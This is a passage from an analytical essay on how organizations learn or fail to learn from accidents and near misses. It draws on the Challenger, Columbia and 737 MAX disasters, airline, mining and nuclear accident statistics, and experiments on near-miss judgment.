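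Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk among themselves, and four managers reversed the recommendation without the engineers. When the call resumed, Marshall's managers asked whether anyone had anything more to say, and nobody spoke. People at the other sites did not know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that many people elsewhere agreed with them and were preparing to cancel the launch. Vaughan suggests that a more open discussion might have ended differently.

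NASA expected quantitative data for every launch recommendation, a standard inherited from the Apollo program that usually improved safety. It worked against the engineers that night because no shuttle had ever flown in such cold, and NASA could get flight data only by launching.

### Foam as a maintenance problem

NASA made many safety changes after *Challenger*. In 2003, 17 years later, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. Cameras at the launch pad had shown a large piece of insulating foam coming off the external fuel tank and hitting the front edge of a wing. During reentry, heat entered through the damage and destroyed the shuttle.

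Foam had struck shuttles many times before. It usually caused minor damage to the protective tiles on the wings, which technicians then replaced. Vaughan says NASA therefore treated the strikes as a maintenance problem rather than a risk to the flight. This was reasonable for the damage NASA had seen, but those strikes were poor evidence of what would happen if a large piece of foam hit the front edge of the wing.

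While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked several times for satellite photographs of the damage. The mission manager refused, in some cases because the engineers had not gone through the required reporting channels. The manager also objected that the photographs would take time and delay the next launch, and that "there is nothing we can do anyway." That last reason was partly circular, because the manager had excluded the engineers from the decision, and they were the most likely to think of something that could be done. Even if nothing could have saved this crew, photographs could have helped to protect later ones.

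The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had not fixed the causes of the *Challenger* accident. No shuttle was lost to a failed O-ring again, so the agency did learn the technical lesson. But when a different part of the shuttle was repeatedly damaged, NASA did not apply the more general lesson about recurring damage. It may have learned that lesson and then forgotten it, as people often say, or it may never have fully learned it. To tell which, one would need to know how managers handled recurring anomalies in the first few years after 1986, when the accident was still fresh.

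The pressures on managers continued after the reforms. In the 1970s NASA's leaders had won approval for the shuttle by promising Congress that it would nearly pay for itself and fly as regularly as a bus. The shuttle's budget assumed a launch rate that it never achieved. Vaughan says that money was available to redesign hardware, but delay was unacceptable unless the data clearly showed a serious threat. Marais's more general explanation is that organizations measure performance over the short term but can observe safety only indirectly and over the long term. A manager can see at once that a launch has been postponed, but may never see the safety benefit of the delay.

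### Flying on after the first crash

Boeing's 737 MAX had a software system called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. One faulty sensor could activate MCAS repeatedly. This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia on October 29, 2018. The pilots fought the system through more than 20 activations before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

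The fullest account of what came before and after is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which staff working for its Democratic majority prepared in 2020. In June 2016 a Boeing employee asked colleagues what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and an engineer answered, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. The next day another engineer asked whether a test pilot's trouble with repeated activations was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but added that a pilot could fight the system and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim," meaning badly out of balance, as later happened in the accident.

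Boeing also had a warning from a simulator, where one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and called the result catastrophic. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that four seconds would be enough. The committee found no evidence that the company had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the airlines about the simulator result.

High-reliability theorists consider simulators one of the main substitutes for learning from real accidents, but Boeing had worked hard to ensure that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training. In June 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot complained that Lion Air might want simulator training, "maybe because of their own stupidity." Even if Lion Air had insisted, the training would have helped only if it included an MCAS failure, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the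 pilots' manual.

After the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on November 6 explaining how to handle a faulty sensor, and the next day the FAA made the procedure mandatory. Neither document mentioned MCAS by name. The FAA's administrator later told the committee that when the agency issued its order, it had already decided that the permanent solution was a design change. The agency had therefore identified the main problem correctly in little more than a week, but it still had to decide whether the planes should fly before Boeing fixed the design.

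On December 3, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, killing over 2,900 people, even with the new order to pilots in force. They expected Boeing to have the fix ready by July 2019. The agency let the planes keep flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the first crash and the second.

The committee points out that this estimate amounts to a crash every two years, which makes the decision look indefensible, but that rate is for the eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft that the analysts assumed. Fewer than 400 were flying by March 2019. At the same rate per aircraft, a fleet of 400 would have a crash about once every 24 years, so the chance of another crash in the eight months before the fix would be about 3 percent. Officials who trusted the estimate may have thought they were taking a small risk for a short time, though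 3 percent is a high chance of killing everyone on a plane.

The bigger problem was that the estimate assumed 99 out of 100 pilots would react correctly. If half had reacted wrongly, the risk would have been 50 times higher, and another crash before July would have been more likely than not. The MAX's own record should have made the analysts suspicious. Before the Lion Air crash, at most about 240 planes had flown for a year and a half, so the MAX had crashed once in fewer than 400 aircraft-years. The estimate implied one crash in about 9,600. A single crash is a very rough guide to a rate, but to believe the estimate, officials had to think the first crash was very bad luck or the new order had cut the risk by a factor of at least 24.

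Some officials seem to have thought the first 737 MAX crash was bad luck. On February 14, 2019, the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, and his colleagues briefed two members of Congress and described the accident as a "one-off." Two weeks earlier, Boeing had written to the agency that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manual remained valid. The two organizations scheduled simulator sessions for March 13 to evaluate training on the revised MCAS. On March 10, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

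Even then the FAA wanted more evidence. By March 12, regulators in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the plane, but that evening the FAA said it saw "no systemic performance issues." The next morning Boeing showed FAA officials how closely the flight paths of the two crashed planes matched, and evidence from the wreckage that the wing flaps had been up, the position in which MCAS can activate. The FAA grounded the MAX that day, three days after the second crash (Fortune, 2020).

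The Transportation Department's inspector general was less critical than the House committee. He found that the FAA's steps after the crashes were in line with its usual process for assessing risk, according to HSToday, a trade news site. But the same review found that the guidance for that process had not changed in over a decade and that the agency lacked measurable data on human factors, according to AVweb, an aviation news site. So the FAA could follow its procedure and still get a badly misleading answer, because the procedure needed a numerical estimate of how pilots behave in an emergency and nobody had a good one.

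### Why one remedy would not have prevented them all

A letter warning utilities might have prevented the damage at Three Mile Island, and American nuclear operators built better channels for such warnings afterwards. A similar letter about the space shuttle's O-rings would not have helped in 1986, because the people who approved the launches already knew the O-rings were being damaged. They needed someone who had not taken part in the earlier decisions to ask why a joint designed to have no damage was repeatedly damaged in flight.

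More reporting alone would not have saved *Columbia* either. The engineers had noticed the strike and asked for photographs, but they had to persuade a manager that it was a different kind of problem from all the earlier strikes. If technicians record a problem as a maintenance issue, people will naturally ask how quickly it can be repaired, and the next report is likely to go to repair staff.

The 737 MAX is the most troubling case for anyone who relies on trial and error. People who learn from near misses at least have the excuse that nothing terrible has happened yet. Here 189 people had died, and Boeing and the FAA were still able to correct the error and knew roughly how. They still kept the planes in service while they worked on the correction. Wildavsky's argument assumes that people stop making an error after they discover it. When the error is built into hundreds of machines already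 in use, they have to stop using the machines, and the pressure to keep using them is strongest just when people learn of the error.

The foreign regulators stopped MAX flights on less evidence than the FAA demanded, before Boeing presented its comparison of the two flights. The FAA had approved the MAX and was still drafting a review of its own work on MCAS, which had so far found no violation of FAA rules. A regulator in that position can't stop the flights without admitting that it may have made a mistake. That doesn't prove that the FAA delayed to protect itself, but it is a good reason to let someone else make the decision.

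### The warnings that nobody investigates

These cases cannot show how often organizations ignore warnings, because investigators chose them after the disaster. Successful responses to warnings leave much less of a record than failures do. If Babcock & Wilcox had warned its customers by letter in 1978, and the operators at Three Mile Island had therefore left the pumps running, the valve would still have stuck. But there would have been no presidential commission, and hardly anyone outside the industry would remember the letter.

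The same problem affects judgments about how clear a warning was. Before the accident, valves had stuck nine times without wrecking a reactor, so a stuck valve was a weak sign of disaster. The engineers' memos were better evidence, and hindsight can't have improved them because they were written before the accident. But an inquiry will usually find a memo like that. If engineers across an industry write 500 worried memos a year and a serious accident happens once a decade, managers receive 5,000 memos for every accident. The one that predicted the accident will look damning when investigators find it, as they will.

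This defense is much weaker when acting on a warning costs little. The engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wanted clearer instructions for operators. The President's Commission estimated the cost of the accident at $1 billion to $1.86 billion. If one such warning in 1,000 prevented an accident of that size, acting on each would be worth at least $1 million, far more than it costs to write to a few utilities. Grounding an airliner or forbidding cold-weather launches is much more expensive, so it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence first. How strong it should be depends on both the size of the possible loss and the cost of stopping.

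Vaughan also warns about hindsight. She writes that signals that later looked like clear reasons to stop the shuttle flights meant something different to the engineers at the time. They saw the O-ring problems among anomalies in every part of the vehicle, interspersed with reassuring test results and some flights without damage. Someone who reads only the O-ring records, without the equally worrying records of parts that never failed, will struggle to understand how anyone missed the danger.

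Vaughan later tried to correct for studying only failure by comparing NASA with air traffic control, which had the same trouble getting money from Congress but stayed mostly safe. Controllers work close enough to hear one another, argue openly about whether they can accept another plane, and since the 1990s have had a legal right to help design new equipment. They also adapt standard procedures to local conditions, which she sees as a way of repairing the system. If two planes had collided, an investigator might have called some of these adaptations normalized deviance.

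The comparison is more informative than another study of a disaster, but Vaughan knew how both organizations had turned out when she made it. They also differ in more than how people talk to each other. Controllers handle thousands of ordinary flights and discover most of their mistakes within minutes, whereas NASA's engineers had an experimental vehicle and 24 flights. Air traffic may have stayed safe because controllers discussed problems openly, or because they had far more small errors to learn from. To separate these explanations, researchers need records from whole industries, including the years when nothing went wrong.

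## Accident records: when industries have become safer through failure

American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in the late 1950s and 3.8 in the early 1980s. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) shows similar declines at almost every other large US carrier. Aircraft, engines and air traffic control also improved over those years, so the decline alone doesn't prove that airlines learned from their accidents. To separate these explanations, researchers compare many organizations over many years. If organizations learn from failure, those with more failures, or more informative ones, should afterwards improve more than otherwise similar organizations.

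### Airlines with varied accidents

Haunschild and Sullivan studied 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997. They counted both accidents, which kill or seriously injure someone or substantially damage the aircraft, and incidents, which are lesser events that affect safety. The average was about four accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. They then used each airline's accidents and incidents over three years to predict its rate in the following year, controlling for its size, age and profits and the severity of the earlier events.

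Airlines that had had more events did slightly better afterwards, but the variety of causes made a larger difference. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 kinds and measured variety as

variety = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an airline's causes that belong to kind i. If every accident had the same single cause, the airline scores 0, and if four causes were equally common, it scores ln 4, or 1.39. They also gave older events less weight. An airline one standard deviation higher in variety across its events had about 1.66 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, roughly 40 percent of the average rate. Having the same kind of cause repeatedly did not make an airline better at avoiding it, except in accidents that had only one cause.

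One airline executive described two accidents that his airline had within a year. In one, a pilot took off without having the plane de-iced. In the other, a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines, and both engines lost oil in flight. The airline could have blamed the pilot and the crew, but because the accidents seemed so different, it looked for something they had in common. It found that everyone involved had been hurrying to get the plane out on time.

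The airline's discovery partly addresses Perrow's point about combinations of failures. If hurried maintenance makes every part more likely to fail, giving mechanics more time reduces the risk from every combination, including those that nobody has seen. If parts fail independently, halving each part's chance of failure would cut the risk of any given three failing together to an eighth.

The statistical evidence is less clear than the executive's story. An airline needs several accidents before their causes can vary, so the variety of causes is closely correlated with the number of accidents (0.82). Some of the apparent benefit of variety may therefore come from having had more accidents. The benefit doesn't appear at the largest airlines. Their accident rates fell as the whole industry gained experience, perhaps because they have departments that study other carriers' accidents, or because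 regulators watch them more closely.

### Finding learning in random numbers

Rocket launches seem ideal for studying failure because failed launches are common and hard to hide. Madsen and Desai examined orbital launches around the world from 1957 to 2004 in *Failing to Learn?* (2010). They found that organizations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that the lessons from failure faded more slowly.

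University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes Desai's example of the space shuttle. On a flight of *Atlantis*, a piece of insulation came off and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little to follow it up. When much the same problem later destroyed *Columbia*, investigators searched thoroughly for the cause and recommended 29 changes.

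However, the usual way of measuring this kind of learning can find it where none exists. Researchers typically predict each outcome from the running totals of earlier successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tests this method on simulated data in which every trial has the same 1 percent chance of failure, so there is nothing to learn. The method correctly found no effect in less than 1 percent of 1,000 simulated datasets. It usually indicated that past failures had made later failures less likely.

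Suppose a rocket company's only failures are its 40th and 100th launches. Launches 1 to 40 have no earlier failure, and that group ends with a failure after 39 successes. Launches 41 to 100 have one earlier failure, and that group ends with a failure after 59 more successes. The same pattern appears in any record, because each failure ends one group and starts the next. A model that compares launches with the same number of past failures will therefore estimate that successes make failure more likely. But the risk over the whole record is flat, so the model offsets this false increase by estimating that past failures make launches safer.

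The same paper then applied the method to real liver transplants in the United States. The results seemed to show that hospitals learned from patients' deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as when a computer assigned the deaths at random. A better test, limited to recent operations, found no such learning in more than 111,000 transplants. If a patient died within a day, the next patient at the same center was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die too, on a base of about 1.1 percent. However, centers averaged about nine days between transplants and the test covered at most the previous ten operations, or three months, so it would miss slower improvements, such as those from a training program that took a year to work.

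*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the launch and airline studies among those that used similar models, but does not claim that their results are wrong. The launch study is more vulnerable to the problem because it used running totals of both successes and failures. Haunschild and Sullivan counted only the last three years of accidents, which is close to the remedy the paper recommends, and their main result concerns the variety of accident causes. But their model included each airline's age, which can produce a milder form of the error. The airline results are therefore better evidence than the launch results that organizations learn from failure.

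### How soon mines and drug companies forgot

The most detailed evidence on how long lessons last comes from coal mining. In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, Madsen (2009) asked whether mines learn from disasters, including those at other mines. His university, BYU, reports that he analyzed 20,864 American mines, which had 938 fatal accidents between 1983 and 2006. After a fatal accident, the chance of another at the same mine was about 85 percent lower for two years. The risk then began to rise, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident reduced the chance of a fatal one by 7 percent for one year.

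The 85 percent figure is less certain than it looks. Madsen says that a mine has a fatal accident about once every 250 years. At that rate, the two-year periods after the 938 accidents would together include only seven or eight further fatal accidents, and an 85 percent reduction would leave about one. Mines with a fatal accident were probably more dangerous than average, so the real numbers were likely higher, but the estimate still depends on the absence of a fairly small number of expected accidents.

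The 7 percent figure may also understate the value of minor accidents, because a mine can have many of them. If each one cut the remaining risk of a fatal accident by 7 percent, ten in a year would roughly halve that risk. The average effect of a single accident does not show whether the reductions compound in this way.

Madsen's data could not show why mines forget, but he suggests that staff turnover is one reason. About 37 percent of mining employees leave each year. If everyone is equally likely to leave, 40 percent of those present at an accident will remain after two years and 10 percent after five, which roughly matches how quickly mines forget. If a mine had a fatal accident every 250 years, learned only from its own accidents and forgot each one after five years, it would be more careful than usual only 2 percent of the time.

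Organizations can also lose interest in a lesson while the people who learned it are still there. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) argue in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* that a serious error draws attention to safety and away from other goals, and that attention gradually returns to those goals. They tested this on 146 drug companies between 1997 and 2004, 48 of which had a serious error, such as having to withdraw a drug for safety reasons. Those 48 companies then applied for far fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles on new clinical trials, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. The extra caution later declined.

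Patents and trials measure effort, not harm to patients, and regulators may have demanded some of the extra testing. It is also reasonable for a company to spend less on a problem it has fixed. Polidoro replies that a period without serious errors is not a good reason to pay less attention to safety. The rule of three supports him when errors are rare, because even a company that had fixed nothing would be likely to go a few years without one.

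### Learning from other people's accidents

Madsen also found that each fatal accident reduced the chance of another at any mine in the country by 2.5 to 3 percent. If Madsen's estimates are right, nearly all the safety benefit went to miners elsewhere, because this small reduction applied to thousands of mines. American mines had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5 percent reduction would prevent about one a year. The 85 percent reduction at the mine that had the accident would prevent less than one hundredth of an accident over two years, if that mine started with the typical risk of one in 250 a year.

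An effect this small is hard to distinguish from the effects of other industry-wide changes. It also grew stronger three or four years after an accident, which BYU attributes to tighter regulation. Mines may therefore have become safer because the government learned from accidents and tightened the rules, whether or not mine managers learned anything.

Railroads also learned from one another under certain conditions. Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, analyzed the accident costs of large American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was far from its target, it benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads. If this holds for railroads that did much better than their target, it is encouraging, because they had few accidents of their own to learn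 from. But *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* also lists this study among those that used similar models.

In *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum describe four ways for a railroad to learn from accidents. It can analyze its own accidents, copy another railroad's response to an accident, adopt the recommendations an outside agency makes after investigating an accident, or follow regulations that an agency bases on patterns across the industry. The last two require an outside body with access to several companies' records, and they can work even when railroads don't share information with each other.

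Organizations that use the same machine and know about its faults may still fail to fix them. Haunschild and Sullivan recount that in 1995 British Airways recommended changes to the Concorde airliner's water deflector. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that Air France had not made the changes.

### Near misses in a familiar category

Organizations may not have to wait for a fatal accident to become safer if they can also learn from near misses. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) tested this with data from 1990 to 2007 on 64 US airlines (Claims Journal, *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses*, 2016). The airlines improved their safety procedures after their own accidents and after those of other airlines. They improved after near misses only when the near miss belonged to a category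 that people already recognized and knew had caused accidents before (Georgetown University, *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*).

Airlines learned from near misses of a particular kind after a plane had already crashed that way. Those near misses then helped them prevent a second crash, but there is little evidence here that they would have prevented the first. This is a serious problem for the view that organizations can learn from near misses instead of disasters.

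Madsen and colleagues cite Southwest flight 1455, which came in steeply and fast at Burbank, California, on March 5, 2000. It went through a metal blast fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. Pilots had landed safely from such approaches before, although the runway was short for a Boeing 737. Investigators concluded that the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway. The earlier landings had therefore been near misses, but pilots who stopped in time had little reason to see them that way. Dillon and Tinsley had already found in experiments that people tend to see near misses as successes.

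Airlines have to ignore most of what goes wrong. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) reports crew errors on 68 percent of flights, so an airline with 1,000 flights a day would have 680 flights to investigate every day. Starting with the errors that have killed people before is sensible and probably prevents more deaths than choosing flights at random. Madsen says airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does, so other industries are likely to do worse. He advises airlines to look for events they once considered unacceptable but now accept because they happen so often.

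### Heinrich's triangle

The idea that organizations can prevent large accidents by studying small ones is much older than high-reliability theory. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers often draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. They have taken it to mean that reducing the minor accidents at the bottom will also reduce the major ones.

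Preventing minor accidents also prevents serious ones when chance alone determines how bad an accident is. If workers trip on a loose step 330 times, most will be unhurt, some will be bruised, and one may break a hip. Fixing the step prevents all of these accidents. Heinrich's ratio was for accidents of the same kind, but managers have often applied it to all the accidents at a company.

Suppose a refinery has 200 minor injuries a year from slips and cuts, and five leaks of flammable gas. Managers buy better boots and gloves, and the injuries fall to 100. Meanwhile, maintenance gets worse and the leaks rise to eight. The total number of incidents has fallen by 47 percent, from 205 to 108, but the risk of an explosion has probably gone up.

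The evidence on whether small and large accidents share causes is mixed. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004), in *Accident versus near miss causation*, compared events on British railways and found significant differences between accidents and near misses in only three of 21 types of cause. But Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and fatal accidents*, found that in Finnish construction, fewer reported accidents went with more deaths. Companies may have reported fewer of their minor accidents, since deaths are much harder to hide, but anyone who judged the danger by the number of reported accidents would still have been misled.

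BP's refinery in Texas City was much like the invented one. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through a stack open to the air, and the vapor exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The refinery's injury rate had been low. In 2007 an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had wrongly taken its improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe from fires and explosions.

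The US Chemical Safety Board also found that flammable vapor had escaped from the same stack in at least eight earlier incidents, which BP had not investigated effectively. The explosion is therefore a good reason to stop judging a plant by its total number of injuries, but not to stop studying near misses like these. BP needed to separate the events that could lead to an explosion from those that could only cause a minor injury, much as American nuclear regulators single out precursors. Managers can only do this if they know how an explosion could happen.

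Coal mining had a similar case soon after Madsen's study. In August 2009, Madsen expected mining to become safer as a result of the collapse two years earlier at the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah, which killed nine people. Eight months later, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29. One disaster can't refute an average across thousands of mines, but this one gives some reason to doubt that injury counts are a good measure of the risk of disaster. According to Aubrey Daniels International's *Wanted*, the head of the company that owned the mine said its mines had fewer lost-time accidents than the industry as a whole, even though inspectors had been recording more and more safety violations.

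The Upper Big Branch explosion began when a small amount of methane caught fire. The Pump Handle quotes an investigation that found that such fires need not become major explosions if a mine has good ventilation, working water sprays and enough rock dust to keep coal dust from burning. All three had failed, and coal dust had built up for miles. A small fire in a well-kept mine and one in a neglected mine would look the same in a list of incidents, but inspectors could have told them apart by measuring the dust.

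### Fewer nuclear accidents, with larger extremes

The nuclear power industry has learned to prevent most of its accidents but not the largest ones. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) estimated the cost of 175 nuclear accidents and incidents around the world. Those that cost more than $20 million became less frequent from the 1970s onward, and their rate dropped markedly after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. It settled at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or slightly more than one a year worldwide.

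The pattern of costs also changed after Three Mile Island. The median accident became about 3.5 times cheaper, but the largest accidents became much larger than the rest. Wheatley and colleagues describe the costs with a formula:

P(cost > x) ∝ x^(−α)

The probability that a nuclear accident costs more than x is proportional to x^−α, with α estimated at 0.5 to 0.6. If α is 0.55, accidents costing more than ten times a given amount are 28 percent as common as those costing more than the amount itself, and accidents costing more than 100 times the amount are 8 percent as common. Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima accident together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events in the dataset combined.

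This looks like what Wildavsky predicted when he wrote that prevention would make surprises rarer but worse. However, the evidence that the worst accidents have become worse depends heavily on Chernobyl and Fukushima. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet type that most countries never built, so the accident may reveal little about the risk elsewhere. The cost of an accident also depends partly on how many people a government evacuates and how thoroughly it cleans up, which has more to do with politics than with how well operators have learned.

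The decline in ordinary accidents is better supported, because it involves many more events. But the timing doesn't prove that operators learned from Chernobyl, since equipment and regulation were improving anyway. If the cost estimate is even roughly right, the number of accidents is a poor measure of nuclear safety, because preventing half of the 173 smaller accidents would reduce the total cost by less than a tenth.

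### Where this kind of learning runs out

The airline, mining and railroad industries each had many separate units and survived many failures. A fatal accident could close a mine, but thousands of others stayed open and could learn from it. An organization destroyed by its worst failure would not survive to make the 85 percent improvement that Madsen found after a mine's own disaster. Smaller accidents may help, but in his data mines learned much less from each one, and the effect was gone after a year.

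Forgetting is also a greater problem when the worst failure is very rare. A mine somewhere in the United States had a fatal accident about every nine days, so miners were regularly reminded of the danger. If an industry has a disaster once in 50 years and people remember it for five, the industry will have only drills and old reports to keep them careful for the other 45.

These industries also changed slowly enough for old accidents to remain relevant. Haunschild and Sullivan used three years of accidents to predict the next year's, which makes sense because airlines fly the same aircraft for decades. If a company replaced its main product every year, most of its accidents over three years would have involved products it no longer sells. It could still use lessons about how its staff work, but lessons about a particular part might no longer apply.

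Learning from other organizations' failures can make up for some of this. The Chernobyl accident destroyed a reactor and contaminated a large region, but operators in other countries survived and could study what had gone wrong. Such learning requires that the damage stay limited, that someone investigate and publish the results, and that other operators have equipment similar enough for the results to apply. They also have to act on what they learn, which Air France did not do with the Concorde.

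Accident records cannot help the first organization to have a new kind of failure, because there are no earlier cases to learn from. If that failure also destroys everyone else who uses the technology, the records cannot help them either. Organizations can still borrow general lessons from other industries, such as one airline's discovery that hurrying to leave on time had contributed to two very different accidents. But they would have to work out where hurrying is most dangerous in their own systems without waiting for a disaster to show whether they were right.

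## Experiments on how people judge near misses and rare events

The 2016 study of airline records found that airlines learned from near misses only when accidents of the same kind had already happened. The reason is hard to find in such records, because airlines with different histories also differ in many other ways. In an experiment, researchers can present two groups with the same hazard and tell only one of them about an earlier near miss.

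### Rating a lucky manager

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, escaped failure by chance, or failed, depending on the version of the story. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure. But if only chance separated the near miss from the failure, the manager's decisions were equally good in both versions. The ratings don't show whether participants were too lenient about the near miss or too harsh about the failure.

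Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with medical decisions, in an experiment with only 20 participants, each of whom saw both good and bad outcomes. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered online replication with 692 people, which found a bias in the same direction. Each participant saw either good or bad outcomes, so they could not compare two identical decisions and notice that only luck separated them. This design is also closer to real life, because a review board sees only the launch that took place, not how the same launch would have gone with worse luck.

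Judging by outcomes can be sensible when the judge knows much less than the person who made the decision. A patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning can still learn something from the surgeon's death rate over hundreds of operations. But a manager who has the full file on one near miss learns very little about the original decision from the fact that nobody died.

Dillon and Tinsley think organizations lose an opportunity to learn when they don't hold managers accountable for near misses. Punishing near misses as severely as failures would treat the two managers equally, but it would also give managers a strong reason to hide near misses, as Sagan would have predicted. An organization could instead examine the decisions behind near misses and failures in the same way, without punishing anyone, although that is hard after a failure that has killed people.

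### Feeling safer at the same odds

In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses change what people do. Participants received data on past failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. In one experiment, students ran the daily operations of a simulated vehicle, could look up estimates of the damage to its wheels, and earned money based on their results. People who knew about the near misses chose the riskier option more often.

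A careful statistician might do the same. Suppose a driver thinks the risk of a breakdown in a storm is equally likely to be 5 percent or 25 percent, for an average of 15 percent. After three storms without a breakdown, the average falls to 11.6 percent, and the driver can reasonably become a little bolder. If engineers had already established the risk in thousands of tests, three more safe trips should barely change the estimate.

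Dillon and Tinsley doubted that this explanation accounts for the results. Their analysis suggests that near misses made the situation feel less dangerous to participants without necessarily lowering their estimates of the probability of failure. They speculate that the feeling comes from associations in memory, while people work out probabilities by following rules. If that is right, giving managers more accurate numbers may not help much, since someone can state the correct risk of a breakdown and still drive into the storm because the last three trips went well.

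### "It almost happened"

People can also find a near miss alarming. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used stories about a cruise, a household facing a hurricane, and an oil rig in the path of a storm to try to explain when near misses alarm people and when they reassure them. They distinguish a resilient reading, in which the disaster did not happen and so the system seems able to withstand the hazard, from a vulnerable reading of the same event, in which the disaster almost happened and so the system seems weak.

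*Close encounters*, Dillon's article for people who work on disaster preparedness, gives the example of a house that escapes a mudslide because of where some trees happen to stand. The owner can conclude that the house is in a safe place or that it was lucky to have those trees. In the experiments, people took fewer precautions against the next hazard when the story presented the event as a disaster that did not occur than when it drew attention to the harm the event almost caused. Tinsley and colleagues, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), write that people who see only a disaster that did not occur "illegitimately underestimate the danger" of later hazards.

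According to AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace safety specialists, people who read the vulnerable version took about as many precautions as people who knew of no near miss. So the vulnerable wording removed the false reassurance but didn't make people more careful than they would otherwise have been. High-reliability theorists, however, expect staff who study near misses to end up safer than staff who have had none. The experiments don't rule this out, because participants mostly chose whether to take a precaution and couldn't investigate the near miss or fix its cause.

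Some reassurance is justified when a safeguard prevented the harm, and someone who reads every near miss as a lucky escape will waste effort on systems that are working well. Tinsley and colleagues studied only good outcomes that depended on chance, and excluded last-minute heroic rescues. An organization cannot tell from either wording whether chance or a safeguard prevented the harm.

Personal tendencies, as well as wording, influence how people judge a near miss. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 people online, that measures how strongly someone tends toward the vulnerable or the resilient reading. The scores predicted how people responded to a near miss in a disaster scenario. Two inspectors could therefore disagree about the same report of a stuck valve partly because they differ in this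 tendency.

### Near misses outside the laboratory

Experts, like other people, seem to treat near misses as evidence of resilience. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied this effect for floods and hurricanes in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, and Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that it appeared among both professional risk experts and the general public.

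Studies of real events are less consistent. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the region later that year. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied whether the unnecessary evacuation made people less willing to leave again, and Dillon reports that it played only a minor part in their decisions. Those residents had a new storm and new warnings to consider, whereas someone reading a short story in an experiment has little to go on besides the near miss.

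A survey of agricultural students in Ireland linked close calls to a higher perception of risk. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter* (2023) reports that 106 of the students, about a quarter, had had a close call on a farm in the past year. Between 78 and 91 percent of them, depending on the hazard, reported a high perception of risk, and they were significantly more likely to do so than the other students. All but one of the 58 students who had suffered a severe injury also reported high risk.

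The survey does not refute the experiments. Students who do more dangerous work may have more close calls and know that their work is dangerous. More importantly, students could report a close call only if they recognized it as one. A student who stepped out of the way of a reversing tractor and thought nothing of it would have reported none. The survey therefore missed many of the people who, according to Dillon and Tinsley, are most at risk of learning the wrong lesson. To include them, researchers would need a record of close calls that did not depend on the students' judgment, such as video from the farmyard.

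Dillon, Tinsley and a few co-authors ran most of the near-miss experiments. A large independent replication, like the one Aiyer and colleagues ran for outcome bias, would make the effect much more certain.

### Learning about rare disasters by trying things

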